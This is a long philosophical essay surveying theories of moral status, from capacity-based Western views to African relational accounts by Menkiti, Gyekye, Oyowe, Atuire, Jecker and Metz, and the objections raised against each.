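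Jaworska and Tannenbaum, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, have proposed a subtler repair. They begin with the way people learn by doing. In their view, a beginner who slowly presses the right piano keys is engaged in an incomplete form of playing, rather than playing badly. Similarly, a baby who joins in a game of "I smile, then you smile" is engaged in an incomplete form of rule-following, and so of practical reasoning. This holds only if the adult can reasonably aim to develop the baby's reason and the game is a feasible way to do so.

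Jaworska and Tannenbaum argue that many severely impaired people can also meet these conditions. Someone who cares for the girl should want her to flourish, and a flourishing human life includes the development of reason. Even if she will never develop it, the carer can use this as a standard for choosing the next best aim. A dog can flourish fully without learning to reason, so its carer has no such standard. If capacities to reason raise a being's moral status, they argue, then so should the capacity to realise them incompletely, which the girl has and the dog doesn't.

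Jaworska and Tannenbaum's proposal comes closer than the others to what most people believe, but they admit that it may fall short. It gives a reason to think that the girl's status is higher than the dog's, but does not show that it is as high as an ordinary adult's. The proposal may also move partway towards the critics' position, because the smiling game needs a response from someone else, whereas the entry classes the capacity to care as non-relational. Jaworska and Tannenbaum reply that the capacity still belongs to the baby, just as the ability to play a squash match belongs to a player who needs an opponent.

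As of July 2026, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still concluded that no theory fully explains the common belief about infants, disabled people and animals. This is a serious failure for philosophers who share that belief, but those who give it up don't have to explain it. The conclusion also applies to the relationship-based theories the entry surveys, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer them to capacity-based ones. The entry doesn't consider Metz's theory, which he thinks can explain why the girl has a higher status than the dog.

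### How much of a capacity is enough

Reason and sentience both come in degrees, so a philosopher who bases moral status on such a capacity must also say how much of it a being needs. A recent paper, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, argues that any answer will be arbitrary. Suppose psychologists could measure autonomy on a scale from 0 to 10, and full moral status began at 5. A being that scored 4.9 would differ only trivially from one that scored 5, and it is hard to see how such a small difference could justify a large one in what others may do to them.

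The usual reply is that the threshold is vague but that this is harmless. Nobody can say exactly where tallness begins, but some people are clearly tall. The paper answers that a vague zone has edges too, and the same question arises about beings on either side of them. Vagueness is also harder to accept when more depends on it. A parent can sensibly tell a child to come in when it gets dark without defining darkness, but a rule about which beings people may kill needs a better justification.

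A law of nature can explain a sharp line, such as the freezing point of water, and so can a convention, such as the pass mark of an examination. No law of nature explains where full moral status begins, and a convention might only reflect the prejudices of the people who made it.

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan tries to avoid a threshold by giving some moral standing to any being with any autonomy, and stronger rights to beings with more. Like other scalar views, this makes people unequal. Giving equal status to every being with any autonomy would avoid that, but it would also make an ordinary adult the equal of an imaginary creature whose only decision, made once every ten years, is to have lunch. The paper adds that nobody has a clear enough account of autonomy to say at what point a being first has any.

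The paper concludes that theories of moral status need thresholds, but that crossing one should raise a being's status only moderately. Any large difference in status between two beings should reflect how far each is from the threshold. Suppose an adult scores 10, a three-year-old 6 and a dolphin 4. The child is only just above the threshold, so her interests can't count for vastly more than the dolphin's. If the adult and the child are equals, the adult's interests can't either. Anyone who holds that the adult matters vastly more than the dolphin must therefore accept that the adult also matters more than the child. The paper recommends keeping the equality of persons and giving up the view that they matter vastly more than animals. A modest medical benefit or an evening's entertainment would then not justify harming a dolphin.

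The paper stipulates the scores in this example. If the psychological gap between dolphins and three-year-olds were wide, it could justify a large difference in status. It would not justify ranking newborns above dolphins, because newborns would probably score lower on any measure of autonomy.

The argument also applies to capacities other than reason and sentience. If the capacity for relationships comes in degrees, a theory that bases moral status on it also needs a threshold for how much is enough.

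## African accounts of becoming a person through community

Kantians and utilitarians disagree about which capacity matters for moral status, but both look for it in the individual. Many African philosophers begin instead with the individual's ties to other people. Some think she becomes a person by taking her place in a community, while others think she is already a person and her community helps her become a good one.

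Atuire draws on the published work of academic philosophers and accepts that no single view could represent 1.4 billion people in 54 countries who speak up to 2,000 languages. In *Rethinking solidarity towards equity in global health*, Atuire and Hassoun (2023) use "African" for ideas that African philosophical writers commonly express. They add that many Africans may not hold these ideas and that some Asian and Western thinkers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Ethics* compares such philosophical work with Aristotle's ethics, which some scholars read as partly an interpretation of Greek experience.

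### Mbiti and Menkiti

The Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti wrote the most famous sentence in this literature: "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." He meant it to sum up an African view of human beings, in which an individual becomes aware of himself and his duties only through other people.

The sentence could mean that nobody survives infancy without care, or that nobody learns to think of herself as "I" without a language that others teach her. Few philosophers would deny either claim. In his 1984 essay "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought", Menkiti took the sentence to support the much more contentious claim that, in African thought, the community comes before the individual and decides who is a person. On this view, a newborn is a human being but has yet to achieve personhood, and she may fail to achieve it.

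In *A social ontology of “maximal” persons*, Oyowe (2021) identifies three practices through which Menkiti thinks a human being becomes a person. A community first incorporates her, for example by naming her and later initiating her into adulthood. She then takes part in its life and carries out the duties of her roles. Other people recognise her as a person to the extent that she does this well, so personhood comes in degrees. If no community has incorporated someone, Menkiti calls them a "dangler" and thinks the word "person" doesn't fully apply to them.

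Menkiti thinks a person needs self-awareness, language and a moral sense, but that these are not enough. He also thinks people develop them only in the company of others. His view therefore adds a social requirement to something like Locke's definition of a person, so anyone too young or too impaired to meet Locke's definition will usually fail to meet Menkiti's as well.

Menkiti gave two pieces of evidence that infants are not yet persons. English speakers, like speakers of many other languages, may call a baby "it" but not an adult. He also observed that African communities mourn older people with elaborate rites but mourn a dead child with relatively little ritual. He thought this difference in mourning reflected a real difference in what the two had become.

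### Gyekye's reply

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought that Menkiti had greatly exaggerated what a community can do. *Person and community in African thought* (Gyekye, 2002), first published in 1992, begins with the evidence about language. Gyekye was surprised that anyone would use English grammar to show what Africans think. Akan has one pronoun for living things, including men, women and dogs, and another for objects such as books, so a baby gets the same pronoun as the oldest man in the village. The Ga-Dangme languages, also from Ghana, have a single pronoun for everything, including stones.

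Gyekye also doubted Menkiti's interpretation of funerals. Many old people get simple ones, because the size of a funeral depends on what the dead person achieved and how much others respected her. The Akan have their own reasons for restraint when a child dies. One belief is that too much grief will make the mother infertile, and another is that it will drive the child too far away to be reborn. People who hold the second belief seem to think that the child matters.

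Gyekye's main argument is that someone must already exist to acquire anything. A girl may gain a good character, a family of her own and her neighbours' respect, but she is the same person before and after she gains them. The Akan may call a man who achieves none of this a "useless person". Gyekye says the man has failed to gain social status but is no less a person.

When the Akan say that a cruel or selfish man "is not a person", Gyekye takes them to mean that the man falls short of how a person can and should behave. He infers that the Akan think of a person as a being with a moral sense, able to tell right from wrong. Infants can't do that yet, but he counts them as persons because they have a potential for it that a colt lacks.

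This appeal to potential has the same problem as in Western theories, since some human beings never had the potential. According to Atuire and Hassoun, Gyekye thought that people still have duties to these human beings because they are human. But then a moral sense, actual or potential, can't be what gives them moral status.

Gyekye had another basis for human worth in Akan beliefs about what a human being consists of. On his account the main elements are:

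- the *okra*, or soul, a spark of the divine that gives a person life and carries her destiny;
- the *sunsum*, or spirit, which accounts for her character and which education can improve;
- the *honam*, or body.

The Akan also believe that people inherit blood and certain characteristics from their parents. Akan scholars interpret these elements differently. Gyekye connected the *okra* with the maxim that all persons are children of God and none is a child of the earth. He argued that anyone who carries something of God has intrinsic worth and deserves respect as an end in herself.

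This is close to the Jewish and Christian idea that God made human beings in his image. Gyekye also thought people could reach the same conclusion without appealing to God, by reflecting on human nature, and cited Kant's argument from autonomy as an example. His account of what gives people dignity is closer to Kant's than to Menkiti's.

Gyekye called his position moderate communitarianism. According to an Akan maxim, a person is not a palm tree, which is complete in itself, and Gyekye agreed that people can develop their abilities only among others. But he thought they can also step back from their community's values and reject some of them, which is how those values change. He concluded that a community only partly makes someone who she is.

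Gyekye did not always use "person" in the same way. In a passage that Atuire and Hassoun quote, he says that moral achievement "earns" someone the status of a person, although he had told Menkiti that nobody can fail at personhood. Both statements can be true if he meant moral excellence in the first and the dignity that everyone has in the second. If Menkiti had only excellence in mind, much of their disagreement is about how to use the word "person". *The Menkiti-Gyekye conversation* (2018) criticises Menkiti for adopting an either-or framework from modern philosophy, and asks whether Gyekye escaped it. Some of the terms of their debate may therefore come from Europe.

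### What a community confers

In *Matolino’s misunderstanding of Menkiti’s African moral view of the person and community*, Ikuenobe (2017) interprets Menkiti as describing a moral ideal. He was responding to the philosopher Bernard Matolino, who had read Menkiti as making a metaphysical claim about what persons are made of. *The function of “it” in Ifeanyi Menkiti’s normative account of personhood* (2017) also interprets Menkiti as describing a moral ideal, and attributes the confusion to a failure to separate three senses of "person".

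Oyowe takes seriously Menkiti's 2004 metaphysical claim that the person who appears at the end of the process is "ontologically different" from the human being who began it. To explain how a community could bring a new kind of thing into existence, Oyowe borrows the American philosopher John Searle's account of money. A ten-dollar bill is money because people collectively accept that certain pieces of paper count as money, not because of anything in its paper and ink. That acceptance lets its holder demand things in exchange for it. Oyowe argues that a human being likewise counts as a person when a community sees and treats her as one.

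This gives Oyowe an answer to Gyekye's main argument. Somebody must exist before the process starts, but that is the human being, and the process then produces the person. He also thinks Gyekye's explanation of why people hold different funerals for the old and the young could be right without refuting Menkiti. The 2016 referendum explains why British people divided into Brexiteers and Remainers, but that doesn't make the two groups any less real. Oyowe admits that his replies don't settle the dispute, because Gyekye and Matolino think that what a thing is can't depend on other people's attitudes.

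The comparison with money makes it easier to see how a status could be both real and conferred. But it doesn't establish what a person may demand that a human being who isn't yet a person may not. A bar association can make someone a lawyer, which allows her to plead in court, but assaulting her was just as wrong before she became one. If personhood is like a licence to practise law, an infant without it could still have full moral status. But if it is what gives people their strongest protection against others, a community can withhold that protection.

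The moral philosopher Zachary Bachman raises this problem in *What We Talk About When We Talk About “Personhood”* (2024), a review of Oyowe's book *Menkiti's Moral Man* on the American Philosophical Association's blog. According to Bachman, Oyowe argues that oppression depersonalises people. Slaveholders in the American South shut enslaved people out of the life of the dominant community, and Oyowe concludes that the enslaved were either not persons or persons to a lesser degree.

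This is a somewhat persuasive description of what slavery does to people. But Bachman reports that Oyowe also says only persons have full moral status. Together, the two claims imply that enslaved people lacked full moral status. Oyowe thinks others owe such people something, but on this view they had no right to freedom that they could claim, and the slaveholder's comparable interests counted for more than theirs. Most people would say that slaveholders refused to recognise a standing that enslaved people already had, but nobody who accepts both of Oyowe's claims can say that.

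Oyowe denies that communities can confer personhood arbitrarily, because the conventions behind it serve lasting human interests in responsibility, desert and survival. Bachman replies that communities have excluded people arbitrarily, as a country club might turn someone away because of the colour of her skin. He also asks which community's recognition counts. Enslaved people had rich norms and traditions of their own, so an enslaved woman could have been a person in their community but not in their enslavers' community.

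Oyowe's book seems to contain an answer to the objection about slavery. Bachman notices that a page before tying full moral status to personhood, Oyowe describes Menkiti as holding that someone could have full moral status without being a person. If so, the objection fails, because a community that withholds recognition does not reduce what others owe to the people it excludes. But then something other than personhood has to explain why those people have full moral status, and Menkiti offers no alternative to the Western theories of this. His essay is clearly about an achievement, and probably about a social standing that goes with it. It is unclear whether the essay is also about moral status, and the claim is much harder to defend if it is.

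Some critics also object to treating personhood as an achievement. Manzini (2018), in *Menkiti’s normative communitarian conception of personhood as gendered, ableist and anti-queer*, argues that the account marginalises women, disabled people or queer people, and should be rejected if it marginalises even one of these groups. The danger is clear where a community expects everyone to marry and have children. Atuire discusses a related study by Camillia Kong of men in Ghana who had survived suicide attempts. Their communities could see such an act as a failure of duty, but the men had felt their duties intensely, especially those that their society assigned to men. Atuire warns that a community which mistakes mental illness for bad character will blame the people who suffer from it.

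### Atuire's two kinds of moral status

In his own 2022 account, Atuire keeps the idea of achievement but doesn't use it to determine whether others owe a person anything. He argues that every human being has object moral status, or a claim on others, whatever she can do and however badly she behaves. Subject moral status varies with how much an agent contributes to the flourishing of the community, for example by being kind and generous. Full moral status requires both object moral status and a high degree of subject moral status.

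Object moral status rests on ties that Atuire thinks help make someone human. In his reading of the Akan elements of a person, the *okra* connects her with the divine, while her spirit, body, blood and inherited characteristics connect her with her mother and father. These connections are part of what she is, so she can't lose them by becoming ill or behaving badly.

Atuire's other example comes from the Bulsa of Ghana's savannah. Their word for a human being, *nurbiik*, means a son or daughter of a person. Everyone is somebody's child, and the Bulsa take this to mean that everyone matters to someone, including her ancestors. They have a saying that a dog never bites its own puppy to the bone. A parent may have to punish a child but will not destroy her, and he thinks people owe one another similar restraint.

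On this account, the severely impaired girl keeps her moral status despite the argument from marginal cases, because she is as much a daughter of persons as anyone else. Atuire counts this as an advantage over Metz's theory, which might leave out someone who could never have a communal relationship.

Being somebody's child can't be the whole explanation, however, since other animals have parents too. The girl's parents have to be persons, and if they are persons only because their own parents were, the same question arises about every earlier generation. Someone who believes in the *okra* can answer that God gives each human being a soul. Anyone who doesn't believe this needs another reason why human descent should matter, much like the secular philosophers who still believed in human equality after they stopped believing that humans are made in God's image.

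Atuire's treatment of nature is hard to reconcile with his definitions. He says that many African peoples believe rivers, mountains and the earth can be wronged, and he criticises Metz for leaving them out. Fishing communities in Ghana, for example, make sacrifices to the gods of the ocean when someone has gone out to sea on a forbidden day. The Bulsa regard murder, rape and the theft of livestock as "spoiling the earth", and part of the remedy is a ritual they call "drinking the earth". In Atuire's scheme, rivers, mountains and the earth have subject moral status, because people see them as agents that help or harm the community, but they lack object moral status. Yet he defines object moral status as being owed duties, so if the earth can be wronged, it should have object moral status too.

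Atuire gives object moral status to human beings but doesn't explain whether someone who kicks a stray dog wrongs the dog. A dog that guards a house might have some subject moral status for its work, but a stray may contribute nothing.

### The case of abortion law

Atuire applies his two kinds of status to abortion. According to figures he cites, only six of the 66 countries that allowed abortion on request in 2021 were in Africa. He thinks campaigners on each side often address just one part of the question, and gives the example of an exchange at a United Nations meeting. Mette Gjerskov, a Danish politician, said that the way to avoid a new colonialism was to let African women decide about their own bodies. Ekeocha, a Nigerian-born activist, replied that she couldn't even translate that idea into Igbo, and that telling African women their ancestors had been wrong about abortion was itself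 colonialism.

Gjerskov considered what a society owes to women, which is part of what Atuire calls their object moral status, but said nothing about whether women's choices would be good for anyone else. Many people in African communities would want to discuss that too. Atuire also finds Ekeocha's reply weak. A language can lack a phrase for an idea that its speakers have, and the traditional Akan expression for abortion, "spoiling the thing", suggests that not everyone saw abortion as an attack on a human life.

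Atuire then argues for access to safe abortion on communal grounds. Families care for their members without first asking whether they deserve it, and he thinks a community should do the same for a woman in distress over a pregnancy. Sometimes the community has caused the distress by shaming women who become pregnant in relationships it disapproves of. He also points to the danger of unsafe abortion, citing World Health Organization figures of 520 deaths per 100,000 procedures in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 30 in developed regions.

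Opponents who care about subject moral status may worry that legal abortion will encourage irresponsible sex and lead people to value having children less. Atuire answers that many women who have abortions already have children, or will have them later in better circumstances. He thinks good sex education for boys and girls would promote responsible behaviour more than a ban would.

This argument could persuade people who distrust appeals to individual rights, but it doesn't address the moral status of the fetus. Atuire gives object moral status to every member of the human species, whatever its capacities, and a fetus already has human parents. If the fetus has that status, the community has duties to it as well as to the woman. If it gains that status only at birth, Atuire needs to explain why ties of descent don't count before then.

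### Emergent Personhood

Jecker and Atuire later developed a theory they call Emergent Personhood, first in the article *Personhood* (2024) and then in their book *What is a person*. They observe that some African accounts of personhood stress good character and success in social roles, while others stress a worth people have regardless of their conduct. They want their theory to address both.

Jecker and Atuire say they take from African philosophy the idea that personhood rests on social relationships, and from Western philosophy the idea that all human beings are moral equals. This division of credit is odd, because Gyekye had found the equal worth of all people in an Akan maxim, and Atuire himself had drawn on Akan and Bulsa ideas to argue that every human being is owed duties. The main change from Atuire's earlier account is that conduct no longer affects anyone's standing as a person.

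"Emergent" refers to the way worth arises from relationships. Capacity theorists usually think a rational being would have the same worth if she were alone in the universe. For Jecker and Atuire, her worth as a person comes from her relationships with other human beings. Nonhuman beings can become persons too, if they have close enough relationships with humans. Jecker and Atuire don't require them to be conscious, so even a social robot could become a person.

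For Jecker and Atuire, human beings don't have to earn their place in this way. Metz quotes their claim that every living human being has a "family-like tie" to all the others. They mean the tie to be an objective fact, so a community can't cancel it by refusing to recognise someone, as it could on Oyowe's reading of Menkiti. A person also keeps the tie if she neglects her duties. Jecker and Atuire deny that it is simply a matter of having human genes, and they hope it can support human equality without appealing to God.

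Metz finds three different accounts of this tie in the book. In some places it is descent from other human beings, which recalls the Bulsa word *nurbiik*. In others it is belonging to the same kind and sharing a human kind of life. In still others it is having mattered to someone. He thinks these criteria would include different beings, and for different reasons.

Cases that support him are easy to find. Suppose a mother abandons her baby at birth and the baby dies before anyone finds her. The baby had human parents but may never have mattered to anyone. A human being built from synthetic cells could share a human life without being descended from anyone. A much-loved dog matters to someone but meets neither of the other criteria. If any one of the three criteria were enough, the dog would be a person on the same basis as its owner, although Jecker and Atuire want to give priority to humans.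 If all three were necessary, the abandoned baby might not be a person.

The reasons also differ. Killing a newborn could be wrong because she is the child of human parents, because she shares in human life, or because somebody loves her. The last reason makes the duty not to kill her seem as indirect as the duty not to damage a neighbour's property. Descent avoids that problem but doesn't explain why having human parents should matter so much. Sharing in human life is the most promising reason, because it is at least clear why people would value it. But some infants are born without most of their brain and can share very little of that life. Jecker and Atuire could say that such an infant is still the same kind of being as everyone else, but that is close to an appeal to species membership, with the difficulties McMahan and others have found in it.

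Metz doesn't think the theory fails for this reason, and he suggests working out which of the three ties best supports equal status for all human beings. He also questions whether the theory should support equal status in every case. He doubts that an infant born without most of its brain has the same dignity as other people, though he thinks people may still have direct duties to it. He expects Jecker and Atuire to reply that one exception will lead to others, perhaps including people with Alzheimer's disease. He suggests recognising degrees of moral status among human beings, but admits that this requires great care to avoid the elitism of Nietzsche and the Nazis.

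## Metz's theory of moral status as a capacity for communal relationship

Metz's theory applies one criterion to both humans and animals. A being has moral status to the degree that it could take part in a communal relationship with ordinary human beings, even if it never has. Philosophers call this view modal relationalism, "modal" because it concerns what is possible. Metz set it out in his 2011 article and developed it in his book *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022). He answered his critics in *Defending a Relational Account of Moral Status* (2024), a chapter in Tosam and Masitera's collection *African Agrarian Philosophy*.

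### Identity and solidarity

For Metz, a communal relationship combines identity and solidarity. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we" and coordinate their actions to reach shared goals. They show solidarity when they help each other out of sympathy and for each other's sake. In later versions of the theory, he adds that the cooperation must be voluntary and trustworthy.

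*Sentience, communal relations and moral status* (Coates, 2025) gives two examples from Metz's book in which one part of a communal relationship is present without the other. The employees of a company may think of themselves as "we" and work together smoothly without caring how one another's lives are going. A philanthropist may care about the people she helps without feeling that she and they belong together. An ideal family has both parts. Metz thinks the nearest English words for this relationship are "friendship" and a broad sense of "love", though it needn't be intimate or lasting.

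A being can take part in a communal relationship as a subject, by identifying with others and caring about them, or as an object, by having others identify with it and care about it. An ordinary adult can be both. A cat can at least be an object, since someone can think of the cat and herself as "we", help it to get what it wants and make its life go better. Metz doesn't require the cat to respond, whereas Noddings's early ethic of care excluded anyone who couldn't respond to another's care.

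### Capacity, relationship and potential

Metz bases moral status on a being's capacity for communal relationship, meaning what it could do or undergo in principle, "without changes to a thing's nature". A man who is asleep, drunk, ill or unwilling to sympathise can still be a subject of such a relationship, and a stranger can still be an object of one even if nobody has heard of her or everyone fears her. If moral status required an actual relationship, hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement would have none. On Metz's account, a hermit has full moral status now because he could rejoin his neighbours, and so does a starving woman in a distant country because she could give and receive friendship.

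Metz's theory also avoids the objection about slavery that Bachman raised against Oyowe. Slaveholders could shut people out of the life of their community, but this didn't remove those people's capacity to love and be loved.

Metz distinguishes a capacity from the potential to develop one. An early embryo may grow into someone who can love, but for now it has no capacity for communal relationship, so it has no moral status. He admits that he chose capacity because he already believed that early abortion is permissible and infanticide is wrong. He suggests that relationalists who think the two are equally wrong should develop a different theory based on potential.

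The distinction between subjects and objects is hard to draw. A newborn can't yet sympathise or think of herself as part of a "we", so Metz counts her only as an object. But a sleeping man can't do these things either until he wakes. Metz could reasonably say that the man has already developed the ability and is just not using it, but this doesn't follow from the phrase "without changes to a thing's nature", because growing up doesn't seem to change a baby's nature.

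### Degrees of status and conflicts of interest

In Metz's theory, a being that can be both subject and object of a communal relationship has full moral status, which he also calls dignity. One that can only be an object has partial status, and one that can be neither has none. Within these groups, large differences in capacity also produce differences in status, but small ones don't. If people were much more able to commune with dogs than with mice, even when they knew all the facts about both, dogs would have a higher status than mice. If people were only slightly more able to commune with dogs than with cats, dogs and cats would have the same status. Metz compares this threshold to the point at which one body is pulled into another's orbit.

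Kai Horsthemke, in his book *Animals and African Ethics* (2015), objects that such a theory could create a hierarchy among ordinary adults, with friendly and generous people at the top. In *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values* (2017), Metz replies that status depends on the capacity, not on how much people use it, and that ordinary adults don't differ enough in capacity to differ in status. An angel might outrank them. He thinks many people would accept that, but anyone who didn't could say that all beings with enough of the capacity are equal.

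Ganya (2023), in *On De Facto Moral Friends and a Two-Level, Multimodal Account*, asks how anyone could measure degrees of friendliness, and by what standard. The orbits also need boundaries, and setting them raises the same threshold problem as using reason or sentience as the criterion.

Metz's 2024 chapter gives two rules for conflicts. When the urgent interests of two beings conflict, those of the being with the higher status come first. But nobody may sacrifice a being's urgent interests for the trivial interests of another, even one with a higher status. People may therefore farm chickens intensively if they have no other source of protein, but not because they like the taste. They may destroy animals' habitats to grow food they need, but not to grow a slightly different kind of maize. Some conflicts remain difficult, such as those over cultural practices that are important to a people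 but harm animals.

### The verdicts

| Being | Can it be a subject? | Can it be an object? | Moral status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Human being too disabled to be a subject | No | Yes, to a high degree | Partial, above a dog |
| Extreme psychopath | No | Yes, to a high degree | Partial, above a dog |
| Newborn | No | Yes | Partial, above a foetus |
| Foetus in mid or late pregnancy | No | Yes, less easily | Partial |
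| Chimpanzee | Perhaps to some extent | Yes | Partial, highest among animals |
| Dog | No | Yes | Partial |
| Early embryo | No | No | None |
| Rock or mosquito | No | No | None |

Metz thinks it is an advantage that one property explains all these verdicts. It explains why putting a live cat in a microwave for fun wrongs the cat, which Kantians find hard to explain. It also explains why a driver should hit a mouse rather than a person, which he thinks is hard for utilitarians to explain.

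Metz also responds to the argument from marginal cases, which compares a severely impaired girl with a dog. He thinks ordinary people are far more able to include the girl in a "we", sympathise with her and act for her sake, so she has a higher status than the dog even if the two have the same mental capacities.

Her status is still lower than an ordinary adult's. If a hospital could save only one of two patients, Metz thinks it should save the one who can relate to others rather than the one who has no awareness of other people. He doubts that his readers would choose between the two by tossing a coin.

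Metz uses his first rule to explain why starving people may shoot a pig for food but not each other. If the rule covers killing as well as rescue, it also seems to let researchers perform a lethal experiment on the girl to save several ordinary adults, because her status is lower than theirs. Metz could add a stronger prohibition on killing people like her, but he would have to base it on something other than her status.

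Metz uses "extreme psychopath" to mean someone who is incapable of any concern for others. In 2011 he wrote that many autistic people have full moral status, since they can cooperate with others and act for their sake. But in his 2022 book he counts extremely autistic people, like extreme psychopaths, among those who can't be subjects. Kantians who ground dignity in self-government would give a psychopath who can reason full moral status, and Metz concedes that his theory probably has no advantage over theirs here. An extreme psychopath may have plans and dread death as much as anyone, so it is unclear why his inability to love should weaken his claim not to be killed.

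On Metz's account, moral status also rises during pregnancy. An early embryo has no goals, and its life can't go better or worse for it. Later, the foetus can feel pain, so people can care about it for its own sake. A newborn cries, looks people in the eye and feeds through her mouth, which makes it even easier to care for her. Metz points out that most rival theories can't rank a newborn above a late foetus if the two have the same abilities.

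But being inside the womb looks like the sort of accidental obstacle that Metz disregards elsewhere. A baby born two months early might have a higher moral status than a more developed, full-term foetus just because people can reach the baby. Metz says foetuses are cloistered by their nature, but birth doesn't seem to change a foetus's nature any more than leaving the hills changes a hermit's.

### The sense in which the theory is African

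Metz draws on three ideas he finds prominent in African philosophy: human dignity, the value of community (as in collective harvesting or decisions by unanimous agreement), and a chain of being that descends from God through ancestors, human beings, animals and plants to rocks. In the traditional view, everything on the chain has a vital force that comes from God, and beings with more of it rank higher.

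Metz keeps the ranking but replaces vital force with the capacity for communal relationship, so that people who don't believe in God or ancestors can accept the theory. Plants and rocks have some vital force, but they have no moral status on Metz's view because people can't commune with them.

Metz calls an idea African if it is more prominent in Africa than in most other places, just as baseball is American even though Japanese and Cuban people play it. His theory fits habits such as greeting strangers, calling people outside the family "sister" or "mama", and preferring reconciliation to retribution. He claims only that his principle would explain these habits, not that most Africans accept it.

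Critics doubt that this is enough. *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory* describes African moral life as deeply connected with beliefs about the afterlife, healing and supernatural powers, which Metz leaves out. Samuel and Fayemi (2020), in *A Critique of Thaddeus Metz's Modal Relational Account of Moral Status*, call the test of capacity "exogenous to African thought". Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status*, objects that Africans typically count the not-yet-born as part of the community, whereas Metz relies on Western intuitions about abortion. Edwin Etieyibo, a specialist in African philosophy, accuses Metz of cultural imperialism for making African morality "less African".

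In his 2025 reply to critics, Metz answers that no people has worked out everything about right and wrong, so each tradition can learn from others. He would drop the view, which some African philosophers seem to hold, that education and work should differ for men and women. He has also argued that the West should become less Western. This defends selective borrowing well, but people who believe in ancestors and vital force may still not recognise the result as their own.

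In *How not to ground an African moral theory*, Flikschuh (2025) questions how Metz sets metaphysics aside. Metz holds that no moral conclusion follows from claims about what exists. Flikschuh argues that he nonetheless relies on metaphysics when he derives people's moral status from a property that is supposed to give them value. She asks whether he is rejecting only African metaphysics, and whether philosophers should be as open to it as they are to Western metaphysics.

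Metz treats the two differently because, he says, claims about ancestors and vital force are hard to support with evidence and have no counterpart in some other major traditions, whereas anyone can see that people cooperate and care for each other. But observing this doesn't show that the capacity to do so gives a being moral status, and Flikschuh's objection seems right about that step.

### Human beings as the measure

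Horsthemke argues that African ethics is centred on human beings. He cites the saying "a person is a person through other persons" and the practice in many societies of calling wicked people "animals". Metz replies that the saying is about how people become good, and that those who live by it would still condemn anyone who tortured animals for fun. He adds that calling people animals is a metaphor for bad behaviour.

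Metz also denies that his theory favours human beings just because they are human, since chimpanzees would have the same status if they could love as people do. Horsthemke thinks apes, dogs, elephants and crows already cooperate and act for each other's sake. Metz answered in 2017 that a subject must have a sense of another's mind, which he thought researchers had yet to demonstrate in animals.

These replies show that Metz doesn't think only humans matter. But in his theory, an animal's status still depends on how well human beings could commune with it. Molefe argues that this makes the theory arbitrary. He imagines the last human being on Earth arranging for nature to be destroyed after her death. He thinks that if this would be wrong, nature probably matters apart from human beings.

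Metz replies that the last human being would wrong the animals, because she could commune with them. He adds that something can be good for its own sake without having moral status, as a piece of music may be. So people could have reason to value forests and mountains even if nobody can wrong them.

Molefe also imagines Martians who love and care for each other exactly as humans do, but can't interact with humans. On Metz's theory, they have no moral status. Metz accepts this as plausible, because people can't owe anything to beings they can neither help nor harm. The Martians might still have dignity, but it would give humans no duties.

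In another version, humans have died out and Martians live on Earth among goats, turtles and pigeons. Molefe thinks the Martians could wrong these animals. Metz accepts the point and says his theory covers only the duties of human agents. This makes it narrower than Kant's theory, which is meant to apply to every rational being.

The alien case is harder for Metz if people can harm the aliens but can't befriend them. The aliens might be intelligent and love their own young, but have bodies and behaviour that prevent any ordinary person from feeling part of a "we" with them. If human factories were poisoning their air, their claim not to be poisoned would seem as strong as anyone's. But on Metz's theory they would have at most a partial status, because their love for each other doesn't count.

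In a footnote to his 2011 article, Metz asks whether his theory gives cute animals a higher moral status than ugly ones, but he doesn't answer. He says that one person's disgust makes no difference, but he also suggests that fish may rank low partly because of "the dispositions of human nature". If people are naturally drawn to large eyes and soft fur, his theory could rank a seal pup above an eel that suffers just as much.

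### Disabled people and equality

As evidence that people are more able to commune with the severely disabled girl than with the dog, Metz notes that they do much more for people like her. Molefe objects that they do more because they already think she has a higher status, which is what Metz needs to prove. People also do more for their own children than for strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower status. Molefe imagines a woman who lavishes care on her pet and feels closer to it than to her maid's disabled daughter, but it wouldn't follow that the pet matters more.

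Metz replies that he is comparing what people in general do for different kinds of beings, so the example of a single employer doesn't count against his view. He also argues that the girl is biologically, psychologically and socially more like ordinary people than any animal is, which makes her easier to commune with. He denies that this is speciesist, since a nonhuman being with a similar nature would have the same status.

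The appeal to likeness is risky, because racists have also claimed that they can't feel part of a "we" with people unlike themselves. Metz can answer that their failure came from ignorance and prejudice, which are accidental obstacles. But he then needs a way to distinguish limits on sympathy that belong to human nature from prejudices that people could overcome. Without one, a defender of animals could say that people's weaker sympathy for dogs is also a prejudice.

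Samuel and Fayemi object that Metz's theory supports the domination of incapacitated human beings. Metz answers that people may not hunt animals for sport or test cosmetics on them, and that doing either to a disabled person would be even worse. This shows that a disabled person has considerable protection, but not that she has equal moral status, and Metz doesn't claim that she does.

### The dead, species and plants

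Molefe's last objection is that a corpse has no goals or welfare, so on Metz's theory it should have no more moral status than a rock. Yet Metz had used the horror of making soap and buttons from murdered Jews to support the idea that humans have a higher status than animals.

Metz says he isn't sure that corpses have moral status. Duties concerning them may be owed to grieving relatives or to the person who has died. He observes that the main rival theories don't give corpses moral status either, since a corpse can't reason or suffer. If people do have direct duties to the dead, he suggests extending status to beings that recently had the capacity. Or a corpse might be an object of communal relationship in a thin sense, because mourners can still think of it as part of a "we".

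Samuel and Fayemi say that the theory can't account for the standing of species. Metz agrees that a species has no moral status but thinks this is the right result. Someone who wiped out a species of beetle for a trivial benefit might feel guilty about the beetles she killed and the people and animals who would suffer from their loss. He doubts that she would feel guilty towards the species itself. Similarly, he thinks a person who destroyed a redwood would feel shame about the tree but not guilt towards it. But reports of guilt are weak evidence, because someone who believed that the tree was kin might feel guilty towards it.

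Coates argues that Metz has misapplied his own theory and that plants and rivers do have moral status. Metz holds that people can show solidarity only with a being that has welfare, meaning a life that can go better or worse for it. He fears that without this requirement knives and cancers might qualify, since each can be a good or bad example of its kind. Coates replies that the theory excludes them even without this requirement, because a collector may care about a knife for its own sake but doesn't think of the knife and herself as "we", and ordinary people can't feel solidarity with a cancer.

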